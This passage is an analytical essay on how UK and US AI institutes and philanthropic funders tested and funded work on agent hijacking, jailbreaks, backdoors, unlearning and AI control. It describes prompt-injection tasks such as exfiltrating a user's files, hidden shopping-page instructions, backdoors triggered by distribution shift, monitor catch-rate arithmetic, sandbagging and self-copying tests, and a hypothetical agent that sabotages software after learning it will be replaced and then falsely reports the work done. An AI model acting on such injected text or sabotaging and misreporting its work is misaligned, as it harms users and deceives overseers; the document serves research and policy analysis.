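The US team also added malicious tasks that AgentDojo lacked. In these, the hijacked agent had to download and run an untrusted program, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a link that an attacker could control to everyone the user was meeting that day. The agent often carried out all three kinds of task.

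### One attempt or twenty-five

Most tests of hijacking count a single attempt, but a language model may respond differently each time, and an attacker can often try again easily. The US team therefore attempted each attack 25 times for five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

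$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.57 and *k* = 25, success would be practically certain, but the measured rate is well below that, at 80%, so the chance of success must vary a great deal from case to case. Some hijackings work almost every time, while others rarely work even after many attempts. Repetition matters most for the cases in between. By the same formula, an attack that works only 5% of the time has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 attempts, though a test with one attempt would make it look like a minor problem.

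The average also combines tasks that differ greatly in harm. The five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The file theft had a low success rate but would do far more damage than the email. Running a malicious program was serious and often succeeded. The US team therefore recommended looking at each task's results as well as the average.

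### A competition with 13 models

Both institutes later helped analyse a much larger test, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted the competition. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. Some agents wrote software, some operated a computer, and others used tools such as email.

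Participants hijacked every model at least once, but this is a weak test because each model faced roughly 19,000 attempts on average. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Some were much easier to hijack than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer, which fits the UK institute's finding about capability and safeguards.

The researchers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with little time could therefore learn more from attacking a strong model than a weak one. Some families of attack worked across many models and settings, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. This means a company can be exposed to attacks developed against another company's product.

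The institutes do not always separate hijacking from misuse. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, part of the UK institute's public library of tests, lists the hijacking test under "safeguards". Developers use similar methods against both, such as training a model to ignore certain instructions, but other defences work against only one. For example, NIST suggests separating the model that reads emails from the one that can send them, which limits the damage from hijacking but does nothing about misuse.

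### What the UK institute pays others to study

The institutes' own staff design and run many of these tests, often with the companies whose systems they attack. The UK institute also gives grants to outside researchers. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) does not list grants among CAISI's official tasks.

The UK institute has run three main schemes:

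- Systemic Safety Grants opened in October 2024. The first round had £4 million of a planned £8.5 million and offered up to £200,000 per project. The scheme concerned the effects of AI on society and infrastructure, so a proposal to make one model more robust would have been at its edge.
- The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, again with up to £200,000 per project. It named safeguards as a priority, along with alignment, society's resilience and methods of controlling AI systems that might not be trustworthy.
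- The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million from the institute and a group of partners that included companies and philanthropies. It offered up to £1 million per project for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend.

The schemes thus put different parts of robustness under different headings. A researcher with a new defence against jailbreaks would probably apply to the Challenge Fund. One who wanted to remove the blind spots of a model that scores other models' behaviour could make a case to the Alignment Project, whose largest award was five times the Challenge Fund's. The institute's published tests focus more on whether a safeguard or agent fails in practice than on why it fails.

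### The renamings of 2025

Britain announced a new name for its AI safety institute on 14 February 2025, and the United States did the same on 3 June. Both governments dropped the word "Safety", but they changed the institutes' remits in different ways.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Main reason given | To focus on serious risks with security implications | To stop limiting innovators while keeping AI secure |
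| Explicitly dropped or discouraged | Work on bias and freedom of speech | Censorship and "burdensome" regulation |
| Added or emphasised | Criminal misuse, such as fraud and child abuse images | Foreign AI systems and international competition |
| Harm from a model acting on its own | Still part of the testing | Not listed as a separate task |
| Work on robustness since | Safeguards and hijacking | Hijacking, and possible backdoors in foreign systems |

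Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the institute's work "won't change". According to the same release, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its original goal in 2023 was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, so the official remit had narrowed.

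Kyle's claim still plausibly describes the institute's actual work. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. There is little sign of a break in its robustness work, since the institute had helped with the US hijacking test before the change and continued to attack companies' safeguards after it. Adam Beaumont, who became director later that year, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the mission had "sharpened and accelerated".

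Even with "Security" in its name, the institute also studied risks that did not come from hostile people. Ten days after the announcement, a minister said in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that the government had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. The institute's December 2025 overview has a section on loss of control, which includes tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers. The best success rate on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute also found that models could sometimes deliberately do badly in an evaluation when told to, but it had not detected one doing so unprompted. DARPA would not have counted any of this as robustness, because there is no outside attacker.

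The overview also covers persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, so the institute did not abandon social questions altogether.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to another part of the change, the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory announced in the press release. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the organisation interpreted the partnership as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, and warned that the systems' vulnerabilities would then threaten national security. The government had described the partnership as a way to assess risks, which is different from using the systems for military purposes. But the UK institute's results support the warning, because a military agent that outsiders can hijack would be a serious liability.

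### The American dispute

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave a more political reason, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would instead be the AI industry's main contact in government, arrange voluntary testing and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries, and oppose what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation.

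The word "demonstrable" could discourage work on dangers that nobody has yet observed, such as a capable model that conceals its aims. It does not hinder work on hijacking, because testers can demonstrate hijacking in an afternoon.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, said the new name signalled a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* gave a more favourable reaction, describing the change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also reported that the centre would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities, while paying more attention to the potential of commercial AI.

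The favourable view fits the technical work on robustness better. CAISI kept the January 2025 hijacking test on its website, took part in the larger competition, and issued a request for information asking companies how they secure their agents. According to MeriTalk, the request listed hijacking and backdoors among the threats. It cited harm to public safety and loss of consumer confidence among the reasons for concern. Concern about consumer confidence suits an office that promotes innovation, but both concerns lead to the same experiments.

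Carvao's view is more convincing about which systems CAISI chose to examine. After the renaming, CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones and found that DeepSeek's were easier to hijack. In some tests, testers more easily tricked them into sending phishing emails, running malicious software and giving away login details. An American company considering a cheap Chinese model needs to know this. But in CAISI's own earlier test, fitting the attacks to one model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, so a comparison between countries is fair only if testers work equally hard to break both sides' models.

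### The position in late 2026

By November 2026 the US centre had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in as director.

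Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

CAISI's earlier reports explained how it had designed its attacks and why a single success rate could mislead, so readers could judge the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised its voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August but had not released it either. Without these documents, outsiders can't tell how much weight the government now gives to hijacking, jailbreaks or anything else.

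The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In October 2026, the British government promised the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Britain's concerns had also moved back towards what "Safety" used to cover. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, a position set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the institute's assessment that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham also said there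 were signs that hackers had used AI to help attack the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week.

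## 2025 to 2026: Open Philanthropy separates safety from security

In early 2025, as the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute, Open Philanthropy prioritised safety over security. It invited proposals for technical AI safety research and told applicants that it cared more about models that misbehave without provocation than about models that give in to an attacker. It had published hardly any conditions for its earlier grants to university robustness researchers, but this time it explained at length what it wanted. A proposal for a better defence of image classifiers would have had little chance.

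### A group named after the security field

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if it received enough good applications. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants could start with a 300-word summary. Open Philanthropy was especially worried that an AI system might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users, and be well placed to achieve them. It called such misalignment speculative, but thought researchers could already do useful work on it.

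Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and starred eight as favourites, including four of the five in a group called adversarial machine learning. The common method in this group is a contest in which one team tries to make an AI system follow safety rules very reliably and a second team looks for cases where the system breaks them. Open Philanthropy considered such contests necessary for making catastrophic failures unlikely. The second team's role is to test the system, so it need not resemble any real criminal.

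| Research area | Favourite | Work that Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment | Yes | Finding inputs that make a model competently break its developer's rules |
| Control evaluations | Yes | Testing safeguards against AI systems that may be working against their developers |
| Backdoors and other alignment stress tests | Yes | Planting hidden misbehaviour to see whether current methods can catch or remove it |
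| Alternatives to adversarial training | Yes | Finding new ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour |
| Robust unlearning | No | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model completely |

### Mistakes and competent violations

In its guide to the research areas, Open Philanthropy required proposals on jailbreaks to deal with competent violations, in which a model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal. The model's actions serve some goal over several steps, or continue to serve it when researchers vary the situation. A model that invents a fact, misunderstands a request or gets sidetracked from a harmless task has only made a mistake. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there is no sharp boundary between mistakes and competent violations.

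This is stricter than the usual test, which counts a jailbreak as successful if the model complies once. Open Philanthropy therefore preferred research on agents, because a goal is easier to recognise in a long series of actions than in a single answer.

Open Philanthropy left out mistakes because it expected "incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers made their models more capable in general. Daniel Ziegler had drawn a similar lesson from Redwood Research's injury filter, and the guide recommends his argument to applicants. If the forecast is right, funding work on mistakes produces only a temporary improvement, which larger models would have brought anyway. But a more capable model could become better at competent violations.

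The rule would exclude the altered panda and the maths problems with added sentences about cats, since both lead only to wrong answers. But it would not exclude agent hijacking. Open Philanthropy compared the rule to the measure used in AgentDojo, the test that the US and UK institutes adapted. That measure counts cases where an agent carries out the attacker's task, but not cases where it only fails at the user's task.

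### Failures that nobody provokes

Open Philanthropy's other criteria for this area were preferences, so a proposal could miss some of them and still be eligible. The most important was a preference for "safety" over "security". Safety meant violations that arise when nobody is trying to cause them, and security meant whether an adversary can cause them. The guide gives no separate reason for this preference, but it fits the worry about accidental goals, because a successful jailbreak is better evidence of what a model will do for a determined user than of what it will do when left alone.

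Open Philanthropy remained open to some research on jailbreaks. One of its suggested projects was to build harder, more realistic harmful tasks for agents and remeasure how often attackers succeed. It had heard that models are easier to jailbreak when a task looks fake, for example because it involves someone called John Doe. If so, existing tests may exaggerate how easily an attacker could misuse a model for a real crime.

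To study unprovoked failures, researchers need some way to tell an accidental input from a deliberate one. Open Philanthropy suggested collecting inputs from real use, in settings without attackers, or choosing inputs with low perplexity. Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{Perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

*n* is the number of words and *p* is the probability that the model assigned to each word, given the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If every word has a probability of 1 in 5,000, as might happen in gibberish, it is 5,000. A limit on perplexity would therefore exclude the meaningless strings that some automated attacks produce, but not a planted sentence such as "Please also send a copy to this address", which is ordinary English. Open Philanthropy seems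 to have recognised that neither definition was good enough, because it offered to fund work on better ones.

Open Philanthropy also preferred to study rules that developers had trained into a model over rules given in a prompt. If a model breaks a rule that its developers worked hard to instil, researchers learn how well current training methods work. Open Philanthropy said that research on prompt injection typically deals with rules in the prompt. That distinction has a weakness, because developers also train models to ignore instructions in the material the models read, so a hijacked agent may be breaking a trained rule as well as neglecting its user's request.

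### Changing the model instead of guarding it

For research on alternatives to adversarial training, Open Philanthropy required applicants to improve the worst-case behaviour of a single model. Filters on a model's inputs or outputs, and other models that monitor it, did not qualify. Open Philanthropy reasoned that monitors have defects too, and that a human attacker or the monitored model itself might find ways around them. It wanted models that never try to break the rules. It still saw value in monitoring, which applicants could propose under control evaluations.

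Open Philanthropy wanted alternatives to adversarial training because, with language models, the method had generalised poorly to new attacks and made the models less capable. It also requires someone to find the harmful inputs first, and searching thoroughly through everything a person might type could become impossible.

One alternative, latent adversarial training, searches inside the network. As a model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The training program alters these numbers directly, without looking for a text that would produce them. A simple version of the objective is

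$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

where *f* is the network up to a chosen layer and *g* is the rest of it. The change δ now applies to the activations, and its total size may not exceed ε. The other symbols have the same meaning as in Mądry and colleagues' formula, except that *y* is now the behaviour the developer wants, such as a refusal. The program looks for the internal change that most encourages bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it.

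The developer still has to decide which changes to allow, the same difficulty that Gilmer and colleagues had raised about images. If real activations vary by about 10 in one direction and about 0.1 in another, and ε is 1, the search covers only a small part of the normal range in the first direction and reaches ten times further than real activations usually go in the second. It can therefore miss states that some unusual text would produce and include states that no text could. Open Philanthropy suggested stretching the permitted region to match how real activations vary, or modelling those activations in more detail.

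Open Philanthropy also mentioned training a model to reason about its developer's rules before answering, and training against a set of harmful behaviours without searching for the prompts that cause them. One of its example projects was to build a model that never helps anyone make a bomb. This is a security problem by most definitions, but it is also narrow, and a model needs skill to give such help, so researchers can tell a competent violation from a failed attempt.

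### An attacker who controls the weights

For backdoors, Open Philanthropy assumed the strongest possible attacker, one who can change any of the model's parameters. Proposals that assumed a weaker attacker, such as someone who can only corrupt the human ratings used in training, were a lower priority or possibly out of scope.

Open Philanthropy's main reason was again accidental misalignment. It compared a model with a planted backdoor to a challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Researchers likewise plant the bad behaviour themselves, then test whether current methods can detect or remove it. A harmful goal that arose in ordinary training could involve any part of the network, so a test that limited the attacker to a few poisoned examples might be too easy. Open Philanthropy also cited deliberate poisoning as a reason for this assumption.

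Open Philanthropy was especially interested in backdoors triggered by a change of circumstances instead of a fixed phrase. A model might behave well until the news in its prompt shows that its training must have ended. The trigger in such cases is a distribution shift, which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between natural shift and attack. In earlier experiments, further safety training had removed some backdoors of this kind, and Open Philanthropy asked for ones that would be harder to remove.

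Among defences, Open Philanthropy preferred methods that detect inputs that trigger a backdoor while the model is in use. It gave lower priority to checking whether a model contains a backdoor, the central task of IARPA's TrojAI programme, because it thought this too difficult when the attacker has full control. IARPA had more reason to pursue that task, since an agency buying a model wants to know whether it contains a backdoor before using it.

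Robust unlearning, the only area in the group without a star, also assumed an attacker with full access, in this case someone who had stolen the model's weights. Such an attacker can retrain the model, so training it to refuse questions about viruses gives little protection. Open Philanthropy wanted developers to remove the knowledge itself.

It proposed a test for this, in which a developer tries to remove 1,000 facts from a model. Attackers then receive the weights and 800 of the facts, and may retrain the model on those 800 in any way they like. If the model can then answer questions about the other 200, the developer had hidden those facts without removing them. The facts must be unrelated, because otherwise the 800 might reveal the rest. Existing methods failed such tests badly, according to the guide.

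### Two invented proposals

The effect of these criteria is easier to see with two imaginary applications to the area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment.

In the first, researchers study an agent that shops online. A customer asks it for a kettle under £40. One seller's page contains hidden instructions to buy a £300 coffee machine and not mention the change. The researchers want to measure how often agents follow such instructions and train agents to ignore them.

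In the second, researchers study what causes an agent to sabotage its own work. A company has asked the agent to finish a new piece of software, and among the project files the agent finds a note saying that the software will replace it. Nobody tells it to interfere, but it quietly introduces a fault and reports that the work is done.

| Criterion | Hijacked shopping agent | Unprompted sabotage |
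|---|---|---|
| Competent violation (required) | Yes, if the agent completes the purchase | Yes, if the fault serves a goal |
| Research on agents | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour that developers clearly tried to forbid | Probably | Yes |
| Failure without an attacker | No | Yes |
| Rule trained into the model | Partly; the main rule is the customer's request | Yes |

Both proposals could be eligible, but the second is much closer to what Open Philanthropy wanted. The shopping proposal would become ineligible if the agent simply misread a price and bought the wrong kettle, even though the customer might lose as much money.

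A different risk in the sabotage proposal is that the fault might be an ordinary programming error. The researchers could check by running the task 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the agent introduced a serious fault in 15 of the runs with the note and only one of the runs without it, lack of skill would be a poor explanation, since the software is equally hard to write either way. Open Philanthropy suggested experiments like this, in which researchers change parts of the input to learn what triggers apparently deceptive behaviour.

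NIST's classification, by contrast, would cover the hijacking as an integrity violation by indirect prompt injection but has no category for the sabotage.

### Whether mistakes are fading

Open Philanthropy's forecast seems reasonable for ordinary use, since larger models misunderstand fewer requests and companies have a commercial reason to reduce mistakes further. The evidence for the forecast is weaker when someone is looking for the mistakes.

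The added sentences that misled DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and the altered panda that fooled leading models in 2026 both caused mistakes in Open Philanthropy's sense. These mistakes persisted despite years of growing capability. But each result is a single measurement, so the two do not show whether such mistakes are becoming rarer or harder to find.

The UK institute found that more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. This supports Open Philanthropy's decision to study competent violations, such as a jailbroken model giving competent help with a crime. The finding is not evidence against the forecast, because Open Philanthropy never expected such violations to disappear by themselves.

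Prompt injection is harder to classify, and the forecast depends heavily on how it is classified. A hijacked agent first misjudges whose instructions to follow, then skilfully carries out the attacker's. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, Florian Tramèr, the ETH Zurich researcher whose work Open Philanthropy had supported in 2018, describes the first step as confusion. An agent receives everything as text and has to work out which parts are instructions and which are data. Tramèr says models have become quite a bit better at this but are "still very, very far from being reliable".

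The hijacking competition that the government institutes helped analyse supports that judgement. If hijacking begins with a mistake, greater capability had not reliably prevented that mistake by 2026. Results from old attacks can also overstate progress, as the US team found when it designed new attacks.

### Why a security researcher would study them anyway

Tramèr considers it particularly frightening that a prompt injection can sit in "completely static data". The attacker writes a web page or document once and does not need to be present when an agent reads it. Within hours of the 2025 release of OpenAI's web-browsing assistant Atlas, researchers fooled it with hidden text in ordinary web pages. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) calls prompt injection one of the most critical weaknesses of agents built on language models.

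Attackers can also turn a rare error into a serious problem. An agent may make a mistake on only one ordinary web page in a million, but someone who discovers the mistake can cause it on every page they write. It does not matter to the attacker whether the agent had a forbidden goal or was merely confused. Even without attackers, a lower error rate may not mean fewer accidents. If agents make a tenth as many errors per task but people give them a hundred times as many tasks, the number of errors rises tenfold.

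With help from a Schmidt Sciences grant, Tramèr and collaborators developed CaMeL, a defence that does not depend on models being reliable. It divides an agent's work between two language models and controls what the agent may do with the data it reads. Schmidt Sciences reports that in a March 2025 study CaMeL stopped all known prompt injection attacks and could still do most of the intended tasks, although the page's summary says "nearly all". Success against known attacks is weak evidence by itself, as Tramèr's earlier work on thirteen broken defences showed. CaMeL is more credible than most defences because it limits the damage from an attack without first having to recognise it.

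CaMeL would not have qualified as an alternative to adversarial training under Open Philanthropy's 2025 request, because it is a system built around models. Open Philanthropy's objection that monitors can miss things is less convincing against a defence that restricts actions. But such restrictions would only partly help in the sabotage example, because the company wanted the agent to write software and so had to permit the activity that the agent misused.

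### The grants that followed

Several published awards list the request as their source. The largest was $1.1 million to Redwood Research for collaborations with outside researchers, according to Good Ventures. Good Ventures also lists $396,000 to Meridian for work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task causes it to behave badly at unrelated ones. Virginia Smith and Steven Wu received $584,108 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025).

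The same area of Open Philanthropy's work, "Technical AI Safety Research", funded a second unlearning project. OptimAI Lab (2025), a research group, announced a two-year grant to develop theory and algorithms for removing knowledge from language models.

Other awards fit the request's subjects but don't name it as clearly. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists two grants from June 2025 on encoded reasoning, in which a model might hide meaning in its written reasoning. Open Philanthropy had starred that area too. The table also includes two later or less specific awards and one that went against Open Philanthropy's stated preferences.

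| Recipient | Amount | Subject | Link to the 2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $1,100,000 | Work with outside researchers | Named in the record |
| Carnegie Mellon | $584,108 | Robust unlearning | Named in the record |
| Meridian | $396,000 | Emergent misalignment | Named in the record |
| OptimAI Lab | Not stated | Unlearning | Same programme area |
| Meridian | $244,614 | Avoiding encoded reasoning | Matches a favourite area |
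| University of Maryland | $218,000 | Encoded reasoning | Matches a favourite area |
| UC Berkeley | $499,597 | Behaviour of leading models | Unclear |
| Waterloo and Carleton | $412,500 | Safer and more reliable agents | Unclear |
| ETH Zurich | $20,000 | Generating prompt injection attacks | Not named |

The three awards whose descriptions mention the request total $2.08 million, about 5% of the planned $40 million, so they are weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy distributed the whole sum. They do show that it followed its rankings loosely, since robust unlearning had no star but received at least one substantial grant. Redwood's award could have supported work in any of the favourite areas, because its description does not specify one.

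The grants on emergent misalignment and encoded reasoning fit the stated preferences well because neither subject requires an attacker. The Berkeley award, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* (2025), also concerns behaviour in general. Emma Pierson was to extend a method that searches large collections of text for features that predict an outcome, then uses a language model to describe those features as hypotheses people can test.

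The Waterloo grant is harder to classify. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes the grant's aim as making agents "safer and more reliable", which could include reducing ordinary mistakes. The grants-search site Granted AI also lists failures of multi-step reasoning among the subjects of Open Philanthropy's safety grants. Such failures would usually count as incompetent, though the competent-violation rule applied only to some of the 21 areas.

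The ETH Zurich grant funded the kind of security work that Open Philanthropy had ranked lower. According to Good Ventures, Xin Chen and Tramèr were to use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to generate prompt injection attacks against agents. The grant was for $20,000, the smallest award in the table.

Open Philanthropy spent far more on security research in which AI is the attacker. In June 2025 it gave UC Berkeley $3.39 million for a benchmark of offensive cyber abilities. Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark* (2024) describes a smaller grant, of $130,000, to Tramèr's group to test whether agents could design attacks that defeat published defences. Open Philanthropy had funded that project through an earlier request about what agents can do. It thus treated adversarial attacks both as a way to test AI systems and as a dangerous ability to measure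 in them.

The 2025 criteria applied to only a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the organisation, by then called Coefficient Giving, made about $400 million in public AI safety grants in 2025, ten times the request's planned budget. It usually found projects through its own research rather than through applications. The bulletin expects the figure to reach $1 billion in 2026 and lists Coefficient Giving as having open calls, but does not mention a successor to the technical request. A separate call on AI governance closed on 25 January 2026, according to Granted AI.

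### Schmidt Sciences keeps the subjects together

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation established by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, drew the boundaries differently from Open Philanthropy. Its AI Safety Science programme, announced in February 2025, awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects, an average of roughly $370,000 each. The recipients included Zico Kolter, who had earlier received one of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter joins new 10m AI safety science program*, he described the subject as "AI safety and robustness".

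Schmidt Sciences' 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, also starts from misalignment, but it covers robustness under distribution shift and calls for improvements that hold both in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. Schmidt Sciences also sought research on how to distinguish the pursuit of an unintended goal from "error, confusion, or brittle generalization". Open Philanthropy had required grant applicants in its jailbreak area to make that distinction, whereas Schmidt Sciences offered to fund research on how to make it.

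The foundation used "goal" cautiously, to mean whatever a system reliably steers towards in different situations, and noted that such behaviour might come from planning, simple habits or playing a role suggested by the prompt. This caution seems wise because a funder who assumes that persistent misbehaviour reflects a goal may choose the wrong remedy.

Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy shared an interest in failures too rare to appear in tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a failure rate *p* is still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level as long as

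$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 successful tests, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million tasks. Testing alone cannot rule out very rare disasters without an enormous number of tests. Open Philanthropy starred research that would estimate the probability of such disasters from the structure of a model's activations. Schmidt Sciences asked more broadly for ways to estimate these probabilities and to tell decision-makers how uncertain the estimates are.

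The foundation would not fund work on finding jailbreaks unless it was connected to the basic science of robustness, nor would it fund safeguards such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. The exclusion of safeguards resembles Open Philanthropy's single-model rule, but it applied to the whole call. It also fits poorly with Schmidt Sciences' promotion of CaMeL as a success of its earlier grants. CaMeL does more than filter text, so a similar proposal might have been acceptable in 2026, but the applicant would have had to explain why it was not just another safeguard.

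In its call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences (2026) offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, with a deadline of 17 May 2026. It warned that proposals for new tests often failed because applicants had not shown that the tests would measure the right thing or keep working once developers trained models to pass them. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar complaint about the small-change measure in 2018.

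Schmidt Sciences also joined a 2026 funding call, worth up to $10 million, for research on the safety of many interacting agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes these as agents that different people build and deploy. The call was about risks from their interactions in general, but an attack on one agent could matter because of its effects on others.

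Researchers who preferred an explicit security label had other options. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports new technologies, offered a *Secure AI Grant* and listed Tramèr among its grantees. The AI Safety Fund paid for evaluations of agents and of AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the industry's Frontier Model Forum. Tramèr had by then received money from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Foresight.

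## Whether the classifications changed what was studied

Florian Tramèr kept studying attacks with money from funders that had quite different ideas of what the work was for and very different formal rules. If that was typical, the classifications may have made little difference to the research.

The table compares four funders on seven problems. A problem is *invited* if the funder asked for work on it, *permitted* if the rules allowed it, and *excluded* if the rules barred it. The UK column combines the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. The Open Philanthropy column covers only the five areas grouped as adversarial machine learning.

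| Problem | GARD, 2019 | Joint NSF programme, 2023 | UK institute's grants, 2025 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical patch on an object | Invited | Excluded | Permitted | Excluded |
| Natural distribution shift | Excluded | Invited | Permitted | Excluded |
| Poisoned training data | Invited | Excluded | Invited | Permitted |
| Privacy attack | Excluded | Excluded | Permitted | Permitted |
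| Jailbreak | Permitted | Excluded | Invited | Invited |
| Prompt injection | Permitted | Excluded | Invited | Permitted |
| Unprovoked misbehaviour | Excluded | Invited | Invited | Invited |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. GARD's 2019 rules permitted jailbreaks and prompt injection only in the sense that teams could add text as an optional extra, and hardly anyone had used a chatbot then. Many of the UK entries depend on a sentence on the *Grants* page of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where the institute welcomes proposals on other topics relevant to safe and secure AI.

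### Where the funders disagree

DARPA and NSF disagreed on four of the seven problems. DARPA invited work on patches and poisoned data and excluded natural shift and unprovoked misbehaviour, while NSF did the reverse. A team could sometimes avoid an exclusion by describing its work differently. For example, researchers who test driving software on signs covered with stickers could attribute the stickers to an attacker when applying to DARPA and to bored teenagers when applying to NSF, and run much the same experiment. This is harder with poisoned data, because the most damaging kinds seldom get into a dataset by accident.

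Open Philanthropy's rules were based on the kind of failure, whereas DARPA's and NSF's were based on its cause. Open Philanthropy excluded adversarial patches and natural distribution shifts that only caused mistakes. A patch that made an agent skilfully pursue a forbidden goal would have been eligible, as would a shift that triggered a backdoor.

The UK's AISI and Open Philanthropy disagree less obviously about prompt injection and poisoned data. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* treats both as third-party attacks, in which an outsider takes control of an otherwise harmless system. It puts misaligned models under a separate heading, control, because developers don't design misuse safeguards to withstand a model that deliberately subverts them. Open Philanthropy saw considerable overlap between the defences in the two cases but noted that the tests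 differ. In a control evaluation, the misbehaving model has to succeed before anyone catches it, which makes the defender's job much easier.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, and the operator shuts the agent down for good after the first catch. A misaligned agent then has a 10% chance of getting its first harmful action past the monitor. An outsider who can try a prompt injection 20 times, with the same odds each time, has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. A funder concerned with misalignment might reasonably be encouraged by this monitor, but one concerned with prompt injection would not be.

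### Three claims that need different evidence

The most modest claim is that a classification selected proposals. To test it, someone would have to compare the winning proposals with the rejected ones, or compare what a funder received under two sets of rules. The joint programme's first round is suggestive, since none of the 11 projects that NSF announced was about attackers. But suppose that, without the exclusion, each team would have had a chance *q* of choosing to study attackers. The chance that none of the 11 would have done so is

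$$(1-q)^{11}$$

If *q* was one in ten, there was a 31% chance that the list would include no research on attackers even if NSF had allowed it, so its absence would have been unremarkable. If *q* was one in four, the chance was 4%. Most of the programme's researchers worked in control theory, formal methods or similar subjects, where *q* may well have been low. NSF certainly excluded research on attackers, but it may not have turned many people away.

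AISI may have the material for a better test. In the Challenge Fund's first three months, AISI received over a hundred applications. It then published a revised list of priorities that followed its own research agenda more closely. Comparing proposals from before and after the change would show how much the wording of the priorities mattered. The comparison would need care because AISI also invited people to reapply, so some of the later proposals could be earlier ones with new introductions.

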